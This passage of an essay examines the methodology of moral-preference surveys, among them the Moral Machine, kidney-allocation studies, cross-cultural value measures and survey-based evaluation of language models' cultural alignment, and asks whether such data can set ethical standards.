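Researchers may explain rankings more often because a ranking is easy to print and seems to need little explanation. They explained how they arrived at the wording in even fewer studies. The true figures are probably lower, because Lo and colleagues included only studies that described in some detail how the attributes were developed. The two reviews cover different experiments, but together they suggest that researchers can satisfy the checklist without telling readers why they left an attribute out.

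There is much less evidence on whether documentation changes how people use data. In the study by Yang and colleagues, datasets with a card that contained text accounted for 95.0% of downloads. But 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, and the creators of popular datasets may have more time and reason to document them. A better test would randomly assign some researchers to see a record of exclusions, then check whether they chose different data or drew more cautious conclusions.

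### An example for the kidney study

A designer could record exclusions on a single page. The table below shows how that might look for the kidney study, but it is not an established standard. The decisions and stated reasons come from Freedman and colleagues, while most of the likely effects are inferences from the study's design. "Not recoverable" means the published paper doesn't contain the answer.

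| Item | Decision | Reason | Who decided | Likely effect on results | Check performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Left out | Impermissible: most participants did not accept it | Researchers, following participants' answers | Respondents may still have guessed it | None reported |
| Medical compatibility | Left out | Unnecessary: the existing algorithm already uses it | Researchers | Probably none | None needed |
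| Dependents | Left out | Too few mentions (18) | Researchers | The effect of age may include guesses about children | None reported |
| Criminal record, expected future, societal contribution, attitude | Left out | Too few mentions (6 to 9 each) | Researchers | Age and cancer may stand in for expected future; otherwise unknown | None reported |
| Other categories from the open question | Left out | Participants named them mainly as things to ignore | Researchers | Not recoverable without the full list | Not recoverable |
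| Ages other than 30 and 70 | Left out | Not recoverable, probably impractical | Researchers | Hides any age at which priority drops sharply | None reported |
| "Treat both patients alike" | Not offered | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Ties and refusals look like preferences | None reported |
| Choices between one patient and several | Not asked | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Scores can't show whether one patient should outweigh two others | Researchers used the scores only to break ties |
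| Patients, donors and medical staff as respondents | Not consulted | Impractical in a proof of concept | Researchers | Unknown | None reported |

If a survey designer excludes an attribute for "too few mentions", readers cannot tell whether it was irrelevant, impermissible or impractical. A designer who had to state which reason applied would need to find out or admit to not knowing.

The published paper also doesn't say who chose the cut-off between 44 mentions and 18, or whether anyone argued for keeping dependents.

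The row on choices between one patient and several shows how recording an omission can prevent misuse. Freedman and colleagues recognised that they had not asked people to weigh one patient against two, so they did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. If they had given dependents the same attention, they might have run a placebo test on guesses about children.

### What a record cannot do

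Designers can't record an attribute that never occurred to them. They can reduce this problem by asking respondents to propose attributes, as Freedman and colleagues did, or by involving the people affected in the design. Only two of the 28 studies that Lo and colleagues reviewed treated patients as partners in the research. Lo and colleagues describe another experiment in which advice from patients and other partners changed the rules on who could take part and the subgroups that the researchers planned to compare. People from outside the team may still miss what the team missed, particularly if the team chooses them.

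Filling in a form can also become a formality. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams at technology companies tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. They reworded other questions to require more than a "yes" or "no". They acknowledge that a candid datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, which gives its staff a reason to be vague. AAPOR requires a general statement about a study's limitations, and researchers could paste the same one into every report.

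An outside reviewer can send back a vague record. According to Weldon, the Roper Center, the largest archive of public opinion surveys, is raising its disclosure requirements and starting to score new submissions for transparency. A team can earn a good score by stating its decisions, even if those decisions are poor. Similarly, when AAPOR launched a scheme to recognise organisations that disclose their methods, it said in a PRWeb statement that it "makes no judgment about the quality or rigor of the methods being disclosed".

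Recording a decision doesn't justify it. The Moral Machine team could have written that it included social status to see whether people use it. That entry would have been complete and honest, but it wouldn't have settled whether status belonged in the survey. It would still have given critics a stated reason to dispute, and reviewers who saw it before the website opened could have asked for a change. For a kidney survey, these reviewers should include transplant patients, who have the most to lose from a bad list of factors.

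The team has to do this review before it collects data. Gebru and colleagues likewise advise dataset creators to read all their questions before they start. The team can also register its plan by filing a dated copy that it can't later alter unnoticed. Freedman and colleagues saw how often each attribute was mentioned before they decided how many to keep. Nothing suggests that they were aiming for a particular result, but a reader can't rule it out. Registering a rule in advance to keep the three most-mentioned attributes would have removed that doubt, although the rule could still have been a poor one.

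Other researchers can also reanalyse the data with a different list of attributes. AAPOR expects its members to share anonymised data on request, within a year of publishing their findings. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses data that the team behind the kidney study shared.

Some reanalyses need only the published figures. Suppose a hospital thinks age should not count. Participants saw every pair of profiles, so one can average the results for the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old with the same drinking and cancer history:

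| Drinking | Skin cancer | Chosen at 30 | Chosen at 70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | no | 94.0% | 56.1% | 75% |
| Rare | yes | 76.8% | 36.3% | 57% |
| Frequent | no | 63.2% | 23.6% | 43% |
| Frequent | yes | 43.5% | 6.4% | 25% |

A 70-year-old who rarely drank and never had cancer originally ranked fourth of the eight profiles. When age is ignored, this patient ties for first. The averages show the ranking under a rule that ignores age, but not how people would have chosen without knowing the patient's age, because they might have guessed it from the patient's health.

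Reanalysis can remove age in this way because participants saw it, but adding dependents would require a new survey. If the team released what the first 100 participants wrote, other researchers could sort the answers into different categories and see whether dependents would then have been included in the list.

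## Checking whether the data describe a culture

Even when researchers document their methods well, their results may not describe the culture they studied. For example, a study might conclude that people in Japan care less than people in France about sparing the young. That claim holds only if the respondents resemble the people of each country, the questions mean the same to both groups, and the list of attributes includes what matters to both. The answers should also stay similar when researchers ask in another way.

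### Who answered

The Moral Machine's users chose to visit the site, and only 492,921 of the 2.3 million, about one in five, filled in the questionnaire on their background. Awad and colleagues report that about 70% of the participants were men. They suggest treating the sample as representative of the tech-savvy internet users who are most likely to buy the first self-driving cars. This could help a carmaker, but findings about early adopters in Japan may not hold for the country as a whole.

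The team checked how much the skew mattered in the United States. They sorted American respondents into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, then weighted each cell to match its share of the population in census data. If women of a certain age, income and education make up 2% of Americans but 0.5% of respondents, each of their answers counts four times. The team dropped twenty cells that had no respondents, which together represented less than 4% of the population. After reweighting, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much, and the five strongest preferences kept their order.

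This check corrects only for the four traits that define the cells. It assumes that, within a cell, people who visited the site are like people who didn't. But a retired teacher who seeks out a game about fatal car crashes may differ from other retired teachers. Awad and colleagues call the assumption strong and the check insufficient. They add that someone would have to repeat the check for the other 129 countries in their comparison.

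Respondents' backgrounds also had little effect on their choices, which helps explain why the reweighting changed so little. One of the largest differences was that men were about six percentage points less likely than women to spare female characters. Raising women's share of the sample from 30% to 50% would move the overall figure by only 1.2 points (0.2 × 6). A six-point difference is not trivial, though, since users as a whole spared women about 56% of the time, which is only about six points above an even split.

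The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each completed one session, they would have judged 202 dilemmas about age. By a standard calculation, the margin of error for that country's age effect would be about plus or minus 0.12. The published country figures for age run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the uncertainty for a country with few respondents can be as wide as the spread between countries.

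### The three clusters

To compare the 130 countries, Awad and colleagues put each country's nine effects on a common scale, then used an algorithm that repeatedly merged the most similar countries into groups. They identified three:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. Within it, the Scandinavian and other Protestant countries form one subgroup and the English-speaking countries another.
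- An Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of high status are much weaker.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It has stronger preferences for the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

The common scale magnifies small differences. An age effect of 0.4 means that visitors spared the young about 70% of the time, and an effect of 0.6 means about 80%. Visitors from the Eastern cluster also favoured the young, but less strongly than others did.

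The team also compared the results with outside measures, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put countries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Countries whose World Values Survey answers differed more from those of the United States also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers (0.49 across 72 countries). More unequal countries tended to have a stronger preference for sparing people of high status (0.41 across 98 countries). More individualistic countries tended to have stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young (0.50 and 0.43 across 87 countries).

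Awad and colleagues argue that these patterns support the data's validity even though the sample was self-selected. Their argument is good because the clusters broadly match an existing cultural map that the team did not use to form them, and people clicking at random would not have produced that match. Sampling error in small countries would also tend to blur such patterns, so the true relationships may be stronger.

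But a correlation depends only on how countries compare with one another. If self-selection had inflated the preference for executives over homeless people by 0.10 in every country, the correlation with inequality would still be 0.41. Self-selection could also have made countries look too similar, if educated internet users in Jakarta and Chicago are more alike than other residents of the two cities are.

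The correlations can't show that the list of attributes is complete either. Suppose people in half the countries believe a car should give special protection to its owner's family, and people in the other half find this outrageous. The Moral Machine had no attribute for belonging to the owner's family, so its nine effects, its clusters and the 0.49 could be the same whether or not this disagreement exists.

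There is direct evidence that groupings of countries depend on what researchers measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions of national culture, including individualism and attitudes to unequal power. It then regrouped them using every subset of the six. With one or a few dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. The match was close only with most of the dimensions included. A tenth attribute in the Moral Machine might likewise have moved some countries to another cluster.

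### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Researchers can compare scores between groups only if people with the same attitude give the same answers whichever group they belong to. This condition is called measurement invariance. In a simple model, a person's answer to a question is

answer = *a* + *b* × concern,

where "concern" is how much the person cares about, say, loyalty, *b* is how strongly the question picks up that concern, and *a* is the answer of someone who has none. Comparing averages requires *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. Suppose two countries have an average concern of 3 and *b* is 1 in both, but *a* is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other, because people there are more inclined to agree with any statement. The averages will be 3 and 3.5, although people in the two countries care equally. To test for this, researchers fit the model to both groups and check whether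 it fits much worse when they force *a* and *b* to be equal.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which hundreds of studies have used, has failed tests of whether its scores can be compared across countries. Its 30 questions measure how much people value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports two failures. In a study of 27 countries, a 20-question version lacked the invariance needed to compare them. In another study, Iranians and Americans differed in how they responded to the questions, so a gap between their raw scores does not by itself show a gap in values.

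*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* tested the short version in 30 societies and concluded, more favourably, that its structure is stable. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a stable structure means only that the questions fall into the same five groups everywhere. Even then, *a* can differ between countries and make their averages misleading.

Awad and colleagues took sensible precautions against differences in language. Bilingual speakers translated the site into nine other languages, and others translated the text back so the team could compare it with the original. The same clusters also appeared among people who had looked only at the pictures. But a picture can mean different things in different places. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed on red, and the team suggest this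 was because they were used to people breaking rules. In a city where everyone crosses on red, doing so may not seem reckless, so visitors from there could condemn recklessness as strongly as anyone else and still be more willing to spare the jaywalker.

### Whose list it is

The psychologist Geert Hofstede had reason to worry that agreement between surveys might be misleading. He had found four dimensions of national culture in an existing survey of IBM employees. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, then found four dimensions in other data, and each correlated with one of Hofstede's. The two men published the match in 1984, but Hofstede (2019) recalls that they wondered how far it reflected "our similar Western researchers' minds".

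Bond asked Chinese colleagues which values a survey should cover. The resulting Chinese Value Survey has 40 items, including filial piety, thrift, chastity in women and protecting one's "face". University students in more than twenty countries rated how important each was to them. Bond and his collaborators published the results in 1987 under the name Chinese Culture Connection. They calculated each country's average rating for each item, then used factor analysis to find groups of items whose averages rose and fell together from country to country.

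They found four dimensions. As Minkov and Hofstede (2010), in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, explain, 20 countries had taken part in both surveys, and across those countries three of the new dimensions each correlated with one of Hofstede's. The fourth had no equivalent. It contrasted these values:

| Rated higher at one end | Rated higher at the other end |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Personal steadiness and stability |
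| Ordering relationships by status | Protecting one's "face" |
| Thrift | Respect for tradition |
| Having a sense of shame | Returning greetings, favours and gifts |

East Asian countries tended to score towards the left of the table, and English-speaking, African and South Asian countries towards the right. The scores also correlated with past economic growth. Hofstede added the dimension to his model and called it long-term orientation.

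The three matches suggest that Hofstede's dimensions were not just a product of Western assumptions. But when Hofstede's and Bond's results agreed earlier, there was no sign that a dimension was missing, and researchers found it only after someone else wrote the list.

Later work supports the new dimension. An African Values Survey, with items proposed by Africans and answered by students in 14 countries, produced a mirror image of it, with African countries at one end and East Asian countries at the other. Minkov and Hofstede also recovered a similar dimension from ten World Values Survey questions, using data from 38 countries. Their version correlated with the original at −0.81, which is negative only because the ends were reversed. The relevant questions had therefore been in an existing survey for years, but researchers needed the Chinese list to know which ones to combine. However,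 only 13 countries had scores on both versions, and some of the questions were loose substitutes for the original items, such as using religious faith to represent personal stability.

A dimension that distinguishes countries also need not describe the people in them. Matthews (2000), in *The Chinese Value Survey*, gave the same 40 items to 151 ethnically Chinese students at Australian universities. Students who valued persistence tended to value personal steadiness too, although the two were at opposite ends when researchers compared countries. Students who rated everything highly could also have produced this pattern. Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) gave the survey to about 1,500 people in German, English and Taiwanese or Chinese samples. Even their best version, with 29 items and two factors, did not fit the data well.

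Researchers still disagree about what the dimension is. Minkov and Hofstede concede that "naming dimensions is a form of art, not exactly science". *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018), which Bond himself later co-wrote with Minkov and colleagues, argues that long-term orientation lacks theoretical coherence and proposes a more focused replacement based on data from 54 countries. The Chinese Value Survey is therefore strong evidence that the first list was incomplete, but weaker evidence about what was missing.

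### Splitting fairness in two

A list can also be too coarse. Critics of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire objected that it neglected equality and treated fairness as a single thing. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think it means rewards in proportion to effort or merit. Suppose one person scores 4 for the importance of equality and 2 for proportionality, and another scores 2 and 4. Averaging these into a single fairness score would give both people a 3 and hide their disagreement.

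Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that measures equality and proportionality separately, along with care, loyalty, authority and purity. They developed it in three studies, covering 25 populations in their local languages:

| Study | Respondents | Populations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,360 | 5 | Develop the questions |
| 2 | 3,902 | 19 | Test reliability and validity across cultures |
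| 3 | 1,410 | 3 | Compare the results with other measures and with the first version |

The researchers conclude that equality and proportionality are distinct, and that the new questionnaire predicts other measures better than the first one. The relationships among the foundations also varied from place to place. According to PsyPost (2024), a psychology news site, conservatives cared more about proportionality and liberals more about equality. A combined score can conceal this kind of difference. In American studies with the first questionnaire, liberals had scored only slightly higher on fairness.

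Atari and colleagues explain in a supplement that they developed the new questionnaire by reviewing the literature and then writing questions for each of the six foundations, whereas the Chinese Value Survey started from local suggestions. Their data could show that two kinds of fairness are distinct because they had written questions about both, but could not reveal a seventh foundation that nobody had written questions about. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context (2024)* treats the revised theory as still open to question and compares it with rivals. The researchers also acknowledge a familiar gap in their samples, which included only people educated enough to complete a survey online.

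The designer of a moral survey about cars or kidneys could combine the two approaches by asking people in each country an open question about what should count, then giving everyone the merged list. People in one country would then also judge attributes that only people in another had proposed. If they gave such an attribute no weight, that would reflect their views rather than an omission from the survey.

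### Whether the answers survive another method

Awad and colleagues compared subsets of their data and found that every effect had the same direction on phones and computers, in people's first sessions and in all sessions together, and whether or not users had opened the written descriptions. The effects were somewhat larger among people who had read the descriptions, so unclear pictures probably did not exaggerate the results. These comparisons rule out many ways the presentation could have skewed the results, but everyone still had to choose between two groups.

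A forced choice makes the differences between clusters ambiguous. Suppose 80% of visitors from one country and 70% from another spare the young. The second country might have more people who favour the old, or more people who think age should not count and pick a group on other grounds. The first explanation suggests a different ranking of lives, and the second suggests a stronger belief in equality. Bigman and Gray offered an equality option only to people in the United States and Britain, so we can't use their results to distinguish these explanations for Japan or Indonesia.

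Researchers could ask a few hundred people in each of several countries the same questions with and without a third answer. If the countries ranked in the same order under both formats, a claim about cultural difference would be much more convincing. If the order changed, the original clusters might partly reflect how people in different countries respond when a question doesn't offer the answer they would give.

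### Testing language models against cultures

Developers and researchers also use surveys to measure a language model's cultural alignment, meaning how closely its answers match those of people in a given country. They usually give the model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with each country's average. This assumes that the model's answers are fairly stable.

Khan and colleagues tested that assumption on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked the model to reply with a number instead of words. Neither change affects the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.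 A test could therefore place a model closer to Nigeria or to Japan depending on whether "very important" came first or last.

The team then looked for values in behaviour. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models to explain their choice before rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.77 on the team's normalised scale) but almost none on attitudes to unequal power (0.015). Some of the other changes were less trivial than the team suggest. For these, the team told the models to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and a sensible person might want different things from a letter in each role. The reversed answers are better evidence of instability because they can't be explained in this way.

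Telling a model which country to represent did not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues compared the distance between models' answers and real people's answers with the distance between the answers of people from different countries. With a standard instruction, the models were about six times as far from people as people were from one another. With a software-optimised prompt that included examples, they were still about twice as far. People from another country would therefore have been a better guide to what Brazilians think than these models answering as Brazilians.

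Such tests can also mislead when a model gives nearly the same answers for every country, because it will seem well aligned with any country that happens to be average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM (2025)* found that when models answered on behalf of different countries, their answers were close together, near the middle of most scales, while the real countries were much further apart. The paper therefore proposes a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country depart from its global average.

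Khan and colleagues also ran a modified version of Mazeika and colleagues' study of how GPT-4o values human lives. In the original study, the model had to choose between outcomes such as saving some number of people in one country or in another. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs. The model again favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they used a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer every time.

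The result resembles Bigman and Gray's finding about self-driving cars, where offering a third answer also removed most of an apparent bias. It does not prove that the model is impartial, because developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal without removing a tendency that appears when it has to choose. An engineer who plans to let a model allocate scarce aid would want to know about that tendency, while one whose system can decline to rank people may care more about the neutral answer. Testing the model only with the neutral option, or only without it, does not support a general statement about what the model values.

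All five models are now old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Anyone who reports a cultural score for a newer model can check this by repeating the easier tests, starting with the one that changes the order of the answers. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the test in advance.

### Wording the claim

Most of these problems become less serious when researchers describe who answered and what they answered. For example, they can replace the inaccurate "Japanese culture" with "visitors from Japan", which is accurate. The table shows how a careful author might rewrite some common claims.

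| Broad claim | Claim the data support |
|---|---|
| People everywhere want cars to spare the young. | Moral Machine users, who were mostly young, educated men, spared the younger group about three times in four when they had to choose. |
| Eastern cultures value the young less. | Users from countries in the Eastern cluster spared the young less often than other users, but still more often than not. The data don't show how many thought age should not count. |
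| Moral Machine results are valid because they match other surveys. | Differences between countries in nine preferences partly follow known cultural differences. This does not test whether other attributes matter. |
| Chinese people are long-term oriented. | Students in East Asian countries, on average, gave more weight to persistence and thrift, relative to steadiness and tradition, than students elsewhere. |
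| Human morality has six foundations. | In online samples from 25 populations, questions about equality and proportionality measured different things, so researchers should score them separately. |
| GPT-4o values some nationalities above others. | GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had no neutral answer, and chose the neutral answer every time it was available. |

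## Checking whether the data can set an ethical standard

Suppose a survey has none of the faults described so far and finds that three quarters of a country's people want self-driving cars to spare the young. It doesn't follow that cars ought to do so. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "cars ought to do what most people want". Asking people whether they accept the premise would only add another fact about what they think.

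There are historical reasons to doubt that widely shared preferences can set an ethical standard. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that almost everyone once held views we now regard as plain prejudice, such as that women should be subordinate. They add that in smaller studies of similar dilemmas, people favoured compatriots over foreigners and sometimes discriminated by race, class or disability.

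Researchers can assume that survey data set an ethical standard without noticing that they have done so. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) explains that engineers who want to check whether a car's decisions are moral need something to compare them with, and survey results are an obvious candidate. The check then measures how closely the car's decisions match the respondents' answers, so the survey data serve as a proxy for moral facts.

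Awad and colleagues mostly avoid treating public preferences as an ethical standard. They write that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of these preferences, which need not be the main basis for policy. A minister who studies the results and then rejects the preference for the young has done what they ask. Near the end of the paper, however, they make a much larger claim when they describe machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what is right and ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". People have defended this claim, or something close to it, on the grounds of democratic legitimacy, the reliability of crowds, and public acceptance.

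### Giving people a say

People should have a say in rules that could lead to their deaths. Engineers have no special right to choose such rules for everyone else, and it isn't clear that ethicists do either. Paulo and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that philosophical expertise keeps the order or wording of cases from influencing people's moral judgments. Savulescu and colleagues add that in a democracy, matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

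This is a good argument for consulting people, but having a say usually includes some influence over the agenda. Citizens can petition for a new law or stand for office, while visitors to the Moral Machine could only answer the questions they were given. The results may therefore give a government some democratic reason to act on the attributes people were asked about, but none to ignore the attributes the survey left out.

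A majority may also have a stake in the question it is judging. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should spare the elderly or the young. They think majority opinion deserves weight in public morality, but not when the majority can sacrifice an identifiable minority.

### Combining many judgments

A large group can be more reliable than its members. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a moral question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three people will be right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet.

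The argument fails if people make the same mistake for the same reason. A simple model of one person's judgment is

judgment = correct value + shared error + personal error.

Averaging over *n* people divides the typical size of the personal error by √*n* but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the personal error is typically 0.5 and the shared error is 0.1, averaging over 10,000 people reduces the typical personal error to 0.005, while the shared error stays at 0.1.

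Omitting an attribute can easily cause a shared error, because every respondent reads the same incomplete description. In the invented kidney example, where respondents guessed which patients had children, a larger sample would bring the estimated age effect closer to 0.35, not to the 0.20 that people would give if they knew who had children. Shared framing can even make a crowd less accurate than its members. If it lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority in a group of 101 people will be right only about 2% of the time.

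The answers a survey allows can have the same effect. Bigman and Gray's forced choice would still have produced a misleading majority for saving women with a larger sample.

Baum (2020) notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who claims crowds reach better moral answers needs a standard of "better", and that using the crowd's own opinion as the standard would be circular. The standard must come from a prior ethical view. But people often turn to the public precisely to avoid imposing such a view, so the argument that crowds are reliable is hard to combine with the argument that consulting them is democratic.

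A more cautious version treats wide agreement as evidence. Savulescu and colleagues think that an intuition gains support when people in different cultures share it, unless bias explains the agreement. That seems reasonable, but visitors from all 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared saw the same nine attributes and chose between the same two answers. Their agreement rules out some local prejudices, but not an error that the format produced everywhere.

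### Choosing rules that people will accept

Awad and colleagues rely heavily on an argument from public acceptance. If people refuse to buy cars that follow an ideal rule, human drivers will go on causing accidents, so a slightly worse rule that people tolerate might save more lives. This argument doesn't assume that the public is right.

People may reject a rule they approve of in a survey. Savulescu and colleagues describe earlier research by members of the Moral Machine team in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a 100-point scale of willingness to buy, participants rated a car that protected them and their family at 50 and one that would sacrifice them at only 19. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives.

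People's acceptance of a rule may also depend on whether they know what it ignores. Someone might approve of sparing the younger person until they learn that the car would kill a 45-year-old mother of four to save a childless man of 30. Researchers could test this by describing the rule to all participants and giving a random half a list of what it leaves out, with examples of who would be worse off. If 70% accepted the rule after the short description and only 40% after the full one, a government relying on the first figure should expect many people to object once they learned what the rule leaves out.

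Unlike the other two arguments, this one makes a testable prediction. But people sometimes accept unjust rules, especially when the rules harm few people. So public acceptance is a much stronger reason to avoid rules people would reject than to adopt rules they like. Governments can also change what people accept. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that governments could offer incentives for buying more ethical cars, or even use coercion.

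### Turning visitors into voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a system that uses Moral Machine data to make decisions. Several of them also worked on the Moral Machine itself. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, whom they call voters.

The system has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
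2. Fit a model to each voter. It describes an outcome *x* by 23 numbers, which include how many characters of each of 20 types it involves, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. Voter *i* has a weight for each number, forming a list **β**ᵢ. The probability that the voter picks *x* over *z* is Φ(**β**ᵢ · (*x* − *z*)). Here Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference between the two weighted totals into a probability, which is 0.5 when the totals are equal.
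3. Average all the voters' weights into a single list, **β̄**.
4. In an accident, choose the available outcome with the highest total, **β̄** · *x*.

The team proved that this outcome would win or tie for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so a designer who accepts the averaged model doesn't have to choose among them. But averaging the weights already combines people's views, and the theorem applies only after that step.

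In 3,000 test cases, the team compared the system's decisions with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging the weights loses little information, but not that the decisions are morally right or that the real visitors would have voted the same way. The team say they can't check how the visitors would have voted. Each visitor made only about 14 choices, and in simulations with ten features instead of 23, even 30 choices per voter led to the right winner only 84% of the time.

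Noothigattu and colleagues admit that many visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of this noise "cancels out". That is plausible for errors that vary from person to person, but not for errors that many people share. They also accept that their choice of features "may be contentious", because it includes gender and profession but leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. Their model has no weights for omitted features, so the car would act as if everyone had agreed to ignore them.

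The system would use the vote only when the law doesn't settle what to do. This is a sensible safeguard against breaking the law, but it may not work for laws that only forbid certain reasons for a choice. Suppose a country forbids cars to take age into account. If a car must hit either a child or an old man, the ban doesn't determine which, so the system would hold its vote, and the averaged weights would favour the child. To obey the ban, the designers would have to remove the influence of age from the weights.

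The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to treating descriptions of people's preferences as votes. Rigley (2022) quotes Etienne's complaint that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge" in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a summary of Etienne's paper. Visitors gave their first reactions, whereas people normally settle ethical questions by reasoning and debate. The website was also originally meant to help understand how people decide, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised only later that the data could be used to automate decisions. People might answer more carefully if they knew they were voting. As Jaques argues, a judgment about one driver's choice also isn't automatically a good rule for every car.

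Some of these problems can be fixed. Members of the team later worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The participants were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These people knew the subject and had a stake in the result, so it makes more sense to call them voters.

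### Correcting people's answers

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to predict what people would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea partly from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Their main example is deciding who should get a kidney.

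The researchers first ask people which features should and should not count, then tidy the answers and add features that ethicists have proposed. New participants check the revised list and can add or remove features. This produces three lists: relevant, irrelevant and controversial. In preliminary surveys, the number of dependents was controversial. Freedman and colleagues had dropped that feature because too few people thought of it, so the extra round of questions can restore a feature that a count of mentions would exclude.

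Other participants then choose between patients who differ in the listed features, and may flip a coin instead. A computer model learns from these choices, and the researchers propose to correct it for three kinds of error:

- To detect ignorance, they would give people different amounts of information and see whether their choices change.
- To detect confusion, they would vary how many features people see, for example three, six or nine.
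- To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race, compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients receive a kidney, and adjust for any difference.

Correcting for confusion could go wrong when a survey leaves out an attribute. Suppose age matters a lot to people when they see three features of each patient but little when they see nine. The longer list may have confused them, or they may no longer need age to guess whether a patient has children. In the second case, researchers who trusted the short-list answers more would bring back the masking that the longer list had removed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion may be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context.

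Their definition of bias relies partly on public agreement. Most participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so the method treats the influence of these features as a bias. If most people in a society wanted religion to count, the same method would treat it as relevant. The researchers say one could exclude such features on other grounds, but those would have to come from outside the survey.

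They don't claim to derive obligations from preferences, and they write that "no mere survey" can show which features should count. Their model is meant to help a surgeon who has to choose a patient at three in the morning. It predicts what that surgeon would decide when rested and well informed, and the surgeon can ignore the prediction. This use is much easier to justify than having the model decide for everyone.

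### Weighing public views against ethical theories

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people justify their moral views by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Savulescu and colleagues adapt the idea for public policy by using the public's judgments instead of one philosopher's. They call their version collective reflective equilibrium in practice.

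Policymakers first screen the survey data, discarding answers that depend on wording or mood and checking that the respondents represent the population. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference that many people hold and several theories support should have the most influence, while one that most reasonable theories reject should have none, however popular it is. Where possible, groups of citizens discuss the issue first, and a smaller group of policymakers and experts then works out a recommendation.

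Savulescu and colleagues try this on three Moral Machine preferences:

| Public preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Depends on the interpretation | Supports | Supports |
| Save the young | Rejects, on the strict reading in the German rules | Supports | Plausibly supports |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects, unless sex affects well-being | Rejects |

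Kantian ethics requires equal respect for each person's dignity, and utilitarianism requires maximizing total well-being. Under this version of contractualism, the standard is what people would choose if they didn't know who in the accident they would be.

The method gives a clear reason to ignore the preference for women. Age is harder because the theories conflict, and Savulescu and colleagues say they have no set procedure for such cases. They suggest that one could give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. The survey would then help decide between the theories, so any error in how it measured the preference for the young would matter again.

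Savulescu and colleagues' screening also seems too lenient. They conclude that the Moral Machine data probably reflect people's robust preferences, partly because the pictures and the written descriptions gave similar results. But both formats let visitors choose between only the same two answers, and Bigman and Gray's results suggest that this restriction affected the responses. Savulescu and colleagues also say that women's preference for saving women was only 0.06% stronger than men's, when the gap was about six percentage points.

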